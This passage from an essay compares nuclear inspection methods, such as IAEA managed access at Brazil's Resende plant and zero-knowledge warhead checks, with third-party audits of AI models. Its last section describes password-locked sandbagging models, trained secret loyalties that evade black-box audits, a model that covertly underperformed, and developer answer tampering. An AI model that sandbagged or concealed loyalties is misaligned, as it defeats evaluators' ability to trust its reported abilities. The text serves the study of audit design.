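A swipe sample can reveal what a badly timed visit misses, because an operator may remove a cylinder in two hours and restore the pipes over a weekend, but will find it much harder to remove every particle from a large hall. Inspectors also don't need to see inside the centrifuges to take one. However, a particle of highly enriched uranium shows that such material was present in some form, but not necessarily that this plant made it. Boyer therefore warns of the need to avoid contamination and understand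 a site's history.

### Brazil covers its centrifuges

Brazil became a hard case for the Hexapartite rules in 2004, when it was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by its navy. Inspectors who came in April could watch uranium arrive and leave, but Brazil barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*. The IAEA wanted to see more of the equipment to make sure the plant would enrich uranium only to the low levels power reactors need.

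Brazil said that its machines used two magnetic bearings where others had one, and that this gave it a commercial advantage. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil also worried that the two-hour rule might not give its staff enough time to cover the sensitive parts. It therefore kept those parts covered permanently.

Palmer and Milhollin, in the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, suggested a different motive, arguing that Brazil was probably trying to hide where the centrifuges had come from. They pointed to evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, had helped the Brazilian programme. Brazil maintained that the technology was entirely its own. An inspector can't tell from a panel whether the bearing behind it is an original design or a stolen one, and knowing its origin wouldn't show what the plant was doing with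 its uranium.

Both sides compromised. On October 19, Brazil showed inspectors the pipes and valves but kept other components hidden behind panels, and the inspectors returned in November to verify the plant's design. On November 25, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He told reporters it would let the agency "do credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

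Under the reported terms, according to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could shroud the bearings in the plant's first module, a group of four cascades, but would have to redesign the casings for later modules. In return for seeing less of the machines, the IAEA got extra seals and surveillance at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

That seems to have satisfied the IAEA, whose spokesperson later said it had the access it needed, the Mail & Guardian reported. The plant is still running, with ten cascades in operation and a second phase planned, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Brazil signs contracts for expansion of its uranium enrichment plant*. In October 2025, inspectors from the IAEA and ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine safeguards agency, attended a course on procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants (ABACC, 2025).

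### The limit on managed access

Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider rights to look for undeclared nuclear activities. Brazil had not signed one when it settled the Resende dispute, but Article 7 of the protocol describes a similar arrangement, called managed access, in general terms. The IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998) with the Holy See is one version of the text.

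The state can ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, keep "proliferation sensitive information" from spreading, or meet safety and security requirements. The state and the IAEA must then make the arrangements, and the state may say in advance where it expects to need them. But the arrangements "shall not preclude the Agency from conducting activities necessary to provide credible assurance" that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

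Under the article, a host may put a curtain over a centrifuge, but it may not hide so much that the inspector can't tell whether the plant is making weapons material. The arrangements must also let the IAEA resolve questions about what the state has declared and any inconsistencies in it.

Other articles prevent managed access from delaying inspections. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice, but it can request access on two hours' notice to any place on a site where its inspectors are already working, or on less in exceptional circumstances. The host's representatives may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. Inspectors may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors.

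The text does not define "credible assurance", so the two sides can still disagree about whether a particular curtain hides too much. According to Durst and colleagues, if a host hides too much, the inspectors fail to meet their objectives, the matter may go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and the agency typically announces another visit once the parties have clarified the limits. The host can still keep the curtain closed if it is willing to accept suspicion and further inspections.

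Managed access is also a common model for inspecting AI developers, but its success at centrifuge plants depended on more than the wording of Article 7.

### Traces outside the secret part

Nuclear know-how and nuclear material were sometimes hard to separate, because at an enrichment plant the material passes through the secret machines. Inspectors had to enter the rooms that held these machines, and the hosts protected the secret by restricting what inspectors saw, when they came and which route they took.

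These restrictions were tolerable because making weapons-grade uranium leaves evidence outside the centrifuge casing, in the pipework, the radiation from the gas and the dust. An AI inspector working under similar restrictions would need an equally reliable sign of a model's dangerous abilities that was visible without access to its weights.

Centrifuge inspections are weaker when the forbidden activity looks like the permitted one. An operator could feed undeclared uranium through the plant and enrich it only to the declared level, leaving the pipes in their normal positions. The gas would pass the 20 percent test, and the dust would match the plant's legitimate product. The material would be useful to a weapons programme with a small secret plant elsewhere because, by Boyer's figures, enriching uranium to 3.5 percent takes about 63 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

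The Hexapartite Safeguards Project did not address undeclared feed. More than twenty years later, Boyer and colleagues found that the IAEA was visiting centrifuge plants up to 21 times a year but could not detect low-enriched uranium made from undeclared feed. In their example, the operator of a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes devotes a fifth of that capacity to undeclared production. The operator would need about 19 days to make 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, the significant quantity for that material.

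They proposed that operators report every cylinder they connect or disconnect to a tamper-resistant computer almost immediately. Inspectors would arrive at random to compare the reports with the cylinders in place, and cameras would catch any attempt to remove one before the inspectors got there. All of this would happen at the stations where gas enters and leaves the process, so inspectors wouldn't need to see a centrifuge. Even so, they would need 13 random visits a year to have a 50 percent chance of catching the operator in the example.

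## Warhead checks: verifying an object that is itself classified

A warhead is the closest nuclear precedent for the weights of an AI model. Its design is one of a state's most closely guarded secrets, the warhead is also the hazard, and under a dismantlement treaty inspectors would have to check the warhead itself. At a centrifuge plant, by contrast, the secret machine is separate from the uranium that passes through it.

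Arms control has mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that treaties between Washington and Moscow took this approach partly because negotiators assumed that missiles and bombers were a good proxy for a country's striking power, and partly because nobody knew how to check a warhead without exposing its design. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. It covered only deployed long-range weapons, leaving out warheads in storage, short-range weapons and retired weapons.

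A stored warhead isn't mounted on a missile or bomber that inspectors can count. If a state promises to destroy it, inspectors need to know that the object entering the dismantling plant is a real warhead, because the state could hand over a convincing fake and keep the original.

### What Article I forbids

At a civil plant, IAEA inspectors may learn a commercial secret as long as they keep it. That arrangement isn't available for warheads, because under Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states with nuclear weapons undertake "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" any state without them to make or acquire them.

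*The Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2008) argues that this obligation logically extends to the IAEA and any other multilateral body. The agency recruits inspectors from many countries, most of which have no nuclear weapons, and a design cannot be taken back once an inspector has seen it. A government that let inspectors study a warhead closely could therefore break the treaty that the IAEA's inspections support.

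Two nuclear powers inspecting each other would have their own reasons for secrecy. Kowitt and colleagues mention details such as a weapon's explosive power relative to its mass and the techniques for making it small. These details could help another state or a terrorist group build or improve a weapon. A rival could also use them to model the host's weapons more precisely, which might undermine the host's confidence in its own deterrent.

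### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began studying how the two countries could put surplus weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. Some of that material would still be in classified form, such as a "pit", the plutonium core of a warhead. The study, known as the Trilateral Initiative, ended in 2002, and Shea headed the IAEA's office for it throughout.

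The participants considered four levels of ambition. The least ambitious was to accept only unclassified material, which would have needed no new system. The second was to accept classified items without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. The third was to confirm that they were, and to identify the model of weapon. The fourth was to start the checks earlier, when crews removed the warheads from their missiles. The participants chose the second, which they considered difficult but achievable. A successful check would show that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that the plutonium had ever been in a bomb.

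They looked first for an instrument that inspectors could use freely because it was incapable of picking up anything classified. They didn't find one. Instead they settled on an attribute check, a test of whether an item has certain agreed properties. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, give the three properties:

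1. The item contains plutonium.
2. Its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium from the kind that power reactors usually produce.
3. Its mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The parties had not set the threshold by 2001 and expected it to vary between inventories.

Two instruments provide the data. A gamma-ray detector identifies the isotopes and their proportions from the energies of the rays. A neutron counter measures the plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once. Suppose the gamma rays indicate a ratio of 0.06 and the neutrons indicate 0.24 kg of plutonium-240. Ignoring the minor isotopes, the item contains:

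**0.24 ÷ 0.06 = 4 kg of plutonium-239, or 4.24 kg of plutonium in all**

The item passes with a threshold of 2 kg. For a real weapon component, the ratio and both masses could be classified, so the inspector sees only green lights.

The inspectors also needed a rule for how many containers to measure. Shea reports that the working group never formally adopted one, but planned its sampling by assuming that cheating with about 1 percent of the stock could matter strategically. If ten of the 1,000 containers in a store were false, inspectors would have to measure about 260 at random to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false container.

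The need for secrecy was meant to be temporary. Sealed containers would go to a conversion plant where the host, out of the inspectors' sight, would turn the plutonium into a form with no classified properties. Instruments around the plant would monitor everything that entered or left, and the inspectors could then measure the converted plutonium by ordinary safeguards methods. They would also enter the plant once a year, under managed access, to check that no warhead parts were piling up inside.

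### How the information barrier worked

Engineers designed the information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed result. Langner and colleagues describe detectors and computers inside shielded cabinets that stop electromagnetic signals from getting in or out. The computers have no hard drives. They run minimal software from read-only memory and keep the classified data in memory that loses its contents when the power fails.

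The system has two modes. In open mode, which uses unclassified test material, the inspector can see all the raw data. In secure mode, the system releases only yes-or-no results, and if anyone opens a cabinet, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data. The measuring instruments receive no signal about which mode is on, so the inspector has some reason to think that equipment that worked properly in open mode will also do so in secure mode.

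American engineers demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. A second followed in the summer of 2000, built outside the initiative but with many of the same experts. It measured six attributes, including the original three. Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information, and they spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way connection so the host could not use it to interfere with the results.

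### Why nobody used it

By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to a model agreement and had more or less settled the first arrangements for two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Shea blames the new governments of George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin for stopping the initiative. Bush's administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included support for it, and Putin's was less enthusiastic than its predecessor. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. Those negotiations never took place, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar at a Vienna research centre.

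Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, also mainly blames the loss of political will, but notes that the parties had not agreed on how to make the equipment trustworthy to everyone, who would pay (one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year), or what would make the removal of plutonium from weapons use irreversible. Mayhew thinks more time would probably have resolved all three questions.

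American and Russian laboratories kept working on the device after 2002. They demonstrated a prototype in 2009 and tested it as late as 2010, to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. But those officials represented the host, and the IAEA would still have had to confirm that the readings were genuine, which was the harder part of the problem.

### The host fears a leak, the inspector a false result

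The host and the inspector need different assurances about the inspection equipment. Certification assures the host that the system reveals no secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter or a chip that stores the gamma-ray data. Authentication assures the inspector that the system works as designed and that nobody has tampered with it, such as by adding a hidden switch that makes every object pass.

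Measures that reassure one side tend to alarm the other. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, observe that people who work on such projects usually conclude that the host must supply the barrier. Certification is then fairly straightforward, but authentication is extremely difficult, because the inspector must examine the host's device on the host's premises, perhaps with the host's tools. The inspector also can't take the device away and open it after it has measured a warhead, because it may still contain secrets.

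If the inspector supplies the device, the host worries that it has been rigged. Mayhew notes that the United States or Russia would have tested IAEA equipment by undisclosed methods, and might have rejected it without giving a reason or returning it. Even a single pass-or-fail light can leak information. If the two sides agree to test whether an item contains more than 2 kg of plutonium, but the inspector secretly sets the threshold to 4 kg, the light reveals whether the item contains more than 4 kg, which the host never agreed to disclose.

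Philippe, Barak and Glaser propose using each measuring device only once. The inspector supplies the device, and the host takes custody of it in the inspector's presence and runs the measurements. The host then records the results in a form it cannot later change, but doesn't yet show them to the inspector. It keeps the device permanently and may destroy it in testing. Once the host is convinced that the device worked as declared, it releases the results. The method works only if the host can determine this by taking the device apart.

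Modern electronics are hard to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital logic or software, using about 500 ordinary parts such as resistors, capacitors and transistors.

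Their device sends a pulse of neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within two short time windows. Slower neutrons arrive later, so each window corresponds to a range of energies. Different isotopes absorb neutrons at different energies. Its circuit blocks everything outside the windows and shows the counts on a row of lights. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness also sits in the beam, so the inspector can't tell how much of the absorption is due to the object. In tests, the counts from highly enriched uranium plates agreed with one another and differed from those of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

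Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of the parts, and the two sides could X-ray those parts or cut samples of them open. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part before delivery. They also haven't worked out how to check the rest of the system, including the detector, its power supply and the cables.

### Comparing an item with a genuine one

The device by Kowitt and colleagues performs a template check, which tests whether an item matches a reference item already accepted as genuine. The Trilateral Initiative's attribute check needed no reference item, but it was easier to fool. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the parties set the thresholds, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. In the earlier example, the host could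 remove 2 kg of the 4.24 kg of plutonium and the item would still pass.

A template check can catch this because the altered item no longer matches the reference. It can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. But the comparison needs a detailed "fingerprint" of each item, which is much more sensitive than three yes-or-no answers. Equipment with an ordinary detector would have to record something close to an image of the warhead and then hide that data.

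Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed never recording the image. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One could prove that a large number isn't prime by writing down two smaller numbers that multiply to give it, but this gives away the factors. A zero-knowledge proof would establish the same fact and keep the factors secret, using a series of questions that the person checking the claim chooses at random.

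### Ten pairs of buckets

In their illustration, Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number, without revealing the number.

Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets in private. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine of the pairs, counts the marbles and confirms that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts those too.

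Suppose each bag holds 7 marbles, and the last two buckets each held 412 before the bags were emptied into them. Bob counts 419 in both. He knows that the bags match, as long as the buckets started with equal numbers, but he can't work out how many marbles each bag held because he never saw the starting number.

The random number has to come from a range much larger than the number of marbles a bag can hold. If Alice picks it from 0 to 999 and Bob knows that a bag holds at most 10 marbles, any total from 10 to 999 is equally likely whatever the bag holds. From a total of 1,004, Bob could infer that the bag held at least 5. For a bag of 7, totals that reveal something come up 1 percent of the time, and Alice can make them as rare as she likes by using bigger buckets, which allow a wider range.

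Now suppose that Alice is cheating, and her bags hold 7 and 5. To hide the difference, she needs a pair of buckets that also differ by two, such as 412 and 414. If she prepares one such pair, there is a 1 in 10 chance that Bob leaves it unopened and she gets away with it. If she prepares two, Bob is certain to open at least one. If Bob insists on a second run with new buckets, her best chance falls to 1 in 100.

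### From marbles to neutrons

For a warhead, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam shines through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through at each point, as in an X-ray photograph. In the 2012 design, each detector worked like a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again. The host would set it to a secret random number beforehand. If it started at 5 and the measurement added 4, it would read 1, and an inspector who saw the 1 would learn nothing about the 4. Two detectors that started at the same number would end at the same number, apart from statistical noise, if they measured identical objects.

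That design still seemed to need electronics, with the usual risks of tampering and snooping. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), the three researchers replaced it with bubble detectors, small tubes containing droplets of superheated liquid. When a neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can boil and leave a visible bubble, which both sides can count without a computer. A simplified version of the inspection goes like this:

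1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, preferably at random from those on active missiles. Both sides track it in a sealed container to the inspection site.
2. They agree on a target count, the number of bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood in the beam. Here it is 1,000.
3. The inspector announces how to turn the items in the beam and where to put the detectors.
4. The host privately exposes two matching sets of detectors to neutrons, so that they already contain some bubbles, and covers them so the inspector can't see how many.
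5. The inspector decides which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test.
6. The host exposes both items to the same number of neutrons while both sides monitor the beam. Then they uncover the detectors and count the bubbles.

The host chooses the starting number of bubbles, the "preload", to make up for the neutrons that a genuine warhead would block. If a real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 440 bubbles at a certain position, the host preloads 560:

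**560 + 440 = 1,000**

Every detector should end up at about 1,000, whatever the warhead's internal design. The inspector already knew that number, so seeing it reveals nothing about the design.

The random variation in the counts mustn't reveal anything either. Bubble counts vary from one exposure to the next, with a typical spread equal to the square root of the average, or about 32 for 1,000 bubbles. If the host preloaded exactly 560 bubbles every time, only the other 440 would vary, and the spread would be about 21. An inspector with enough readings could square that spread to recover the 440. The host can prevent this by making the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies randomly and the total spread returns to 32.

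### Why a cheat has to guess

Suppose the host presents a dummy that lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles at the same position. With the correct preload of 560, the dummy's detector would end at 1,060. The host could prepare a special preload of 500 for the dummy, but the inspector decides where each set goes. If the inspector puts the special set behind the real warhead, the counts are:

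**Real warhead: 500 + 440 = 940**

**Dummy: 560 + 500 = 1,060**

A difference of 60 at one detector could be chance, but the same pattern across many detectors could not. The host escapes only if the inspector happens to choose the assignment that suits the dummy, which has a probability of one half. If they repeat the inspection with freshly prepared detectors and a new random choice each time, the probability of exposing the cheat after five rounds is:

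**1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, or about 97 percent**

This assumes that a mismatch always shows up. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for a test that sometimes misses one. Suppose the host presents ten items, one of which is the real reference, and the test overlooks a mismatch 10 percent of the time. A host with one fake, or with nine, escapes either by guessing the assignment correctly (1 in 10) or by guessing wrongly and being lucky with the test:

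**0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19**

A 19 percent chance of escaping detection may be low enough to deter a government, especially since the attempt could expose the secret. A detector that ends at 940 reveals something about the preload, and so about the warhead. Physics World reported in *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* that John Finney of University College London called this a "nice twist".

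### Cubes under a black box

The early tests were computer simulations. In one from 2013, the object was a British calibration device 18.9 cm across, made of rings of tungsten and other materials. The simulated cheater replaced the tungsten with lead. With 60 to 65 detectors, the best statistical test missed the substitution less than 1 percent of the time, at a threshold that would also flag 5 percent of genuine items for retesting.

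Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tried the method with real neutrons. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes hidden under an aluminium hood. They placed seven bubble detectors behind it, preloaded to end at about 1,200 bubbles in total over ten exposures. When they tested the correct pattern, the counts varied around the target by about as much as chance would predict, so an inspector would have learned nothing about the cubes.

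The researchers also tested four fakes. Three were a mirror image of the correct pattern, a version with an extra steel cube and a version with a steel cube missing, and the counts clearly revealed all of them. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. Chance alone would produce its result about 1.3 percent of the time, and the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

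The experiment showed that the basic method works for simple objects. It used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy, whereas a real inspection would need several orientations and energies. A fake made of a different material can block the same number of neutrons as the original at one energy but not at another.

### Objections from a weapons laboratory

Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, convened a panel in September 2014 to look for weaknesses in the idea. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) published the findings in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*. The panel liked letting the inspector choose detectors and items at the last minute, and thought this could be useful with other measuring techniques too, but it had three main objections.

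One limitation is that the method shows only that items match. If the host presents only identical empty containers, they will all pass. The inspector therefore needs at least one item that is certainly a warhead, and must be able to include it in every round of tests. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), which describes a different template check, treats this as an open question for the whole approach, because a full answer would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

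Glaser, Barak and Goldston would take the reference warhead from an active missile, reasoning that a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. Marleau and colleagues reply that the host could have planted a fake there, and suggest choosing several warheads from a large missile field and checking that they match each other. If the host had hidden ten fakes among 100 missiles, the chance that five random picks would all be fakes is about 3 in a million. A mixture of real and fake warheads would fail to match. To be confident of passing, the host would have to put dummies on nearly all its missiles and give up much of its deterrent, so random selection seems to answer the objection for a country with many deployed weapons of the same type.

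The panel also worried that accidents could expose the secrets of a host that followed all the rules, not just one that cheated. If the item is slightly out of position, its edges will show up in the counts. If the neutron source fails to turn on, the detectors will contain only the preload, which is a complete negative image of the warhead. Small errors could also add up over many inspections, even if every test passed. And if the inspector wants to see the equipment reject a fake to be sure that it works, the rejection may reveal part of the preload.

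Marleau and colleagues suggest mixing up the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector would see that some counts were wrong without knowing where they came from. They aren't sure that the remaining numbers would be harmless. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) describes another safeguard, in which someone photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped. The host checks the detectors in private and releases them if they contain no secrets. The inspector can then compare them with the photographs to check that the host hasn't altered them. The host could still refuse to release a bad result and blame an accident, so the inspector would have to decide how many refusals to tolerate.

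Time was the third concern. A computer can repeat a cryptographic test in seconds, but a neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. If each round has a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, reaching 99 percent confidence takes seven rounds, or 14 exposures if both items go into the beam each time. At an hour per exposure, checking 1,000 warheads one by one would take one set of equipment about 19 months of nonstop use.

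Testing many warheads together is much faster. Philippe, Barak and Glaser describe comparing 25 items with one reference, using 26 preloaded sets that the inspector assigns at random. A host with a single fake escapes detection only if the set it altered to hide the fake is assigned to that item, which happens 1 time in 26. The inspector therefore has a 96 percent chance of catching the fake with 26 exposures, about one per item. However, the panel's point about honest mistakes becomes more serious when one misaligned item can spoil a whole batch.

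### Where the precedent stops

Warhead inspectors faced the problem of checking an object that is both secret and hazardous decades before AI raised it. The argument's first premise, that inspectors can measure what matters without touching the secret, was never true of all nuclear inspection. Engineers responded by restricting the measurement's output with an information barrier, or by designing a measurement that never records the secret. Both ideas carry over to AI. Sealed hardware could test a model and release only the score, and cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs about models. But the nuclear versions are prototypes and experiments that no treaty has relied on, so they are much weaker evidence than the IAEA's decades of centrifuge inspections.

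Warheads and model weights also differ in what a match would establish. If an item matches a genuine warhead in its materials and structure, the match largely establishes that it is a warhead of that type. The inspector can then answer the treaty's question without knowing how powerful the warhead is or how it works.

Matching is easier for a model than for a warhead, because a computer can compare two files exactly, with no neutrons or statistical noise. But confirming which model it is doesn't establish what it can do. An inspector might confirm that the weights in a data centre are identical to a reference copy that evaluators tested last year and found unable to help with a cyberattack. The model could still be dangerous if the tests missed an ability or if newer software gets more out of the same weights.

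## Testing a model through queries alone

The commonest way to inspect a commercial AI model leaves the weights on the developer's servers, and the inspector only exchanges text with the model. When Casper and colleagues looked at outside audits of leading models in early 2024, most of the ones they knew of had worked like this. A typical test has five steps:

1. The developer gives the inspector an account on its interface, the kind of connection that business customers use, and says which version of the model will answer.
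2. The inspector's software sends a prompt that sets a task, such as breaking into a test computer.
3. The developer's chips run the model and send back its answer.
4. The software repeats the task many times and then moves on to the next one.
5. The inspector scores the answers, using an automatic check, a human expert or another model.

Suppose there are 200 tasks, the software runs each one 50 times, and the average answer is 1,000 tokens long:

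**200 × 50 × 1,000 = 10 million tokens**

The inspector ends up with a success rate for each task and a transcript of 10,000 answers.

Testing a model through queries alone is much like measuring at the boundary of an enrichment plant, where inspectors weigh the cylinders that go in and out but never open a centrifuge. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists similar advantages for query-only audits, which are easy to repeat and carry less risk for the developer than deeper access.

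However, checks at the boundary can reveal less about a model than about a uranium plant. Uranium that enters a plant has to leave it, stay inside or show up as a gap in the accounts. Nothing forces a model's abilities to appear in its answers, and a model may have an ability for years before anyone sends the prompt that brings it out.

### What leaves with the answers

A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the whole transcript comes to about 40 megabytes. A weights file of one terabyte is 25,000 times as large:

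**1,000,000 MB ÷ 40 MB = 25,000**

Nobody could rebuild a large model's weights from the small amount of text that testing by query produces, but queries have exposed small parts of commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

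The number of bytes in a text is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Working instructions for making a nerve agent would fit in a few kilobytes, so a test for that ability produces a hazardous transcript whenever the model passes.

Developers can also use a model's answers to transfer some of its abilities to a weaker model without copying any weights. In this process, called distillation, they send the stronger model thousands of prompts, keep the good answers and train the weaker model to predict them token by token.

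This doesn't always take much text. The Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The inspector's transcript would contain twice as many answers, but they would cover only 200 tasks.

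Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of querying its Claude models on a much larger scale, in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. At four bytes per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of text, about the size of the weights file and at least 15,000 times the size of the inspector's transcript.

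### How much distillation explains

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

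The agencies' advisory places DeepSeek's distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek used. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about the details, though it doesn't disprove the accusation.

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic is closer to the official's view, saying the Chinese models' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

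Interconnects questions whether distillation is crucial, partly because training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and the training reinforces whatever worked. The attempts should come from the model being trained, so another model's answers help mainly at the start. DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a developer can skip even that initial help, though less efficiently.

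Both sides have something at stake. Anthropic sells the models in question and supports export controls on chips, while Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs. The technical argument still seems strong enough to cast doubt on the "critical core" claim. It doesn't show that distillation is harmless, since a rival may save a lot of time and money by copying a few valuable skills.

For a model already on sale, an inspector's 10 million tokens add very little to what a rival could buy. The risk is greater with an unreleased model, or one the developer has supplied without its refusal training, because the inspector may hold the only copies of that model's answers outside the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British think tank RUSI, lists "capability reconstruction" as a security risk of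 outside testing, separate from theft of the model. An inspector can reduce this risk by guarding the transcripts, which is much easier than guarding a copy of the weights.

### Which model is answering

Inspectors who see only text must trust the developer about which model produced it. Bucknall and colleagues note that the most profitable version of a model may not be the one that does best in an audit, so a developer has a reason to swap them. Inspectors can look for a swap using the approach in *KBF* (2026), which is to ask obscure factual questions that different models tend to answer differently, though firm proof of a model's identity requires other methods.

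A developer could also use the right model but tamper with individual answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, networks that give a yes-or-no answer. The simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's true answer to an input with its opposite answer to a similar input. The auditor, also a trained network, had to spot the replacements.

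The auditor's accuracy was scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final yes-or-no answers, the auditor scored about 0.5 however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score and activations raised the average to about 0.69. A developer can easily flip an answer, but it is harder to fake several layers of activations that fit the question. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for language models, since a page of text gives an auditor much more information than a yes or a no.

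An inspector could try to prevent special treatment by posing as an ordinary customer. But a serious test looks much like distillation, because it involves sending many similar prompts about a few valuable skills. Anthropic looks for that pattern, and the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. An undercover inspector might therefore unknowingly measure a deliberately degraded model, whereas one who registers openly gives the developer a chance to prepare.

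### When a model holds back

Even the right model may fail a test by chance, as in the earlier example of a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. It may also underperform systematically, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. A red team built "password-locked" models, which perform poorly unless the prompt contains a secret password. A blue team had to work out which of five models were password-locked.

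An inspector has almost no chance of guessing the password. Eight random lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations, so a million guesses would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of success. The red team also trained its models to imitate weaker ones, so their mistakes looked natural and query-based tests failed to expose them. The blue team classified one of five models correctly. When it was allowed to retrain the models, it got two right, a difference small enough to be luck.

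Hidden loyalties can be just as hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular party under narrow conditions, then tried to detect this with five query-only techniques. None of the techniques worked on any of the models when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, even if they knew the conditions that triggered the behaviour. Knowing the favoured party raised detection only modestly.

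The study used 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge, which is a small sample for detecting rare behaviour. If a loyalty shows in one answer in 100, 30 answers will miss it about 74 percent of the time. A larger test might have found more.

Researchers planted the behaviour in both experiments. But in November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some tasks, so inspectors can't assume the behaviour occurs only when researchers plant it.

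Queries test the model only in its current form, so they don't show what it could do if a thief retrained it. Casper and colleagues note that query-only access doesn't let an auditor study the model separately from any filter around it. When a request is refused, the refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model.

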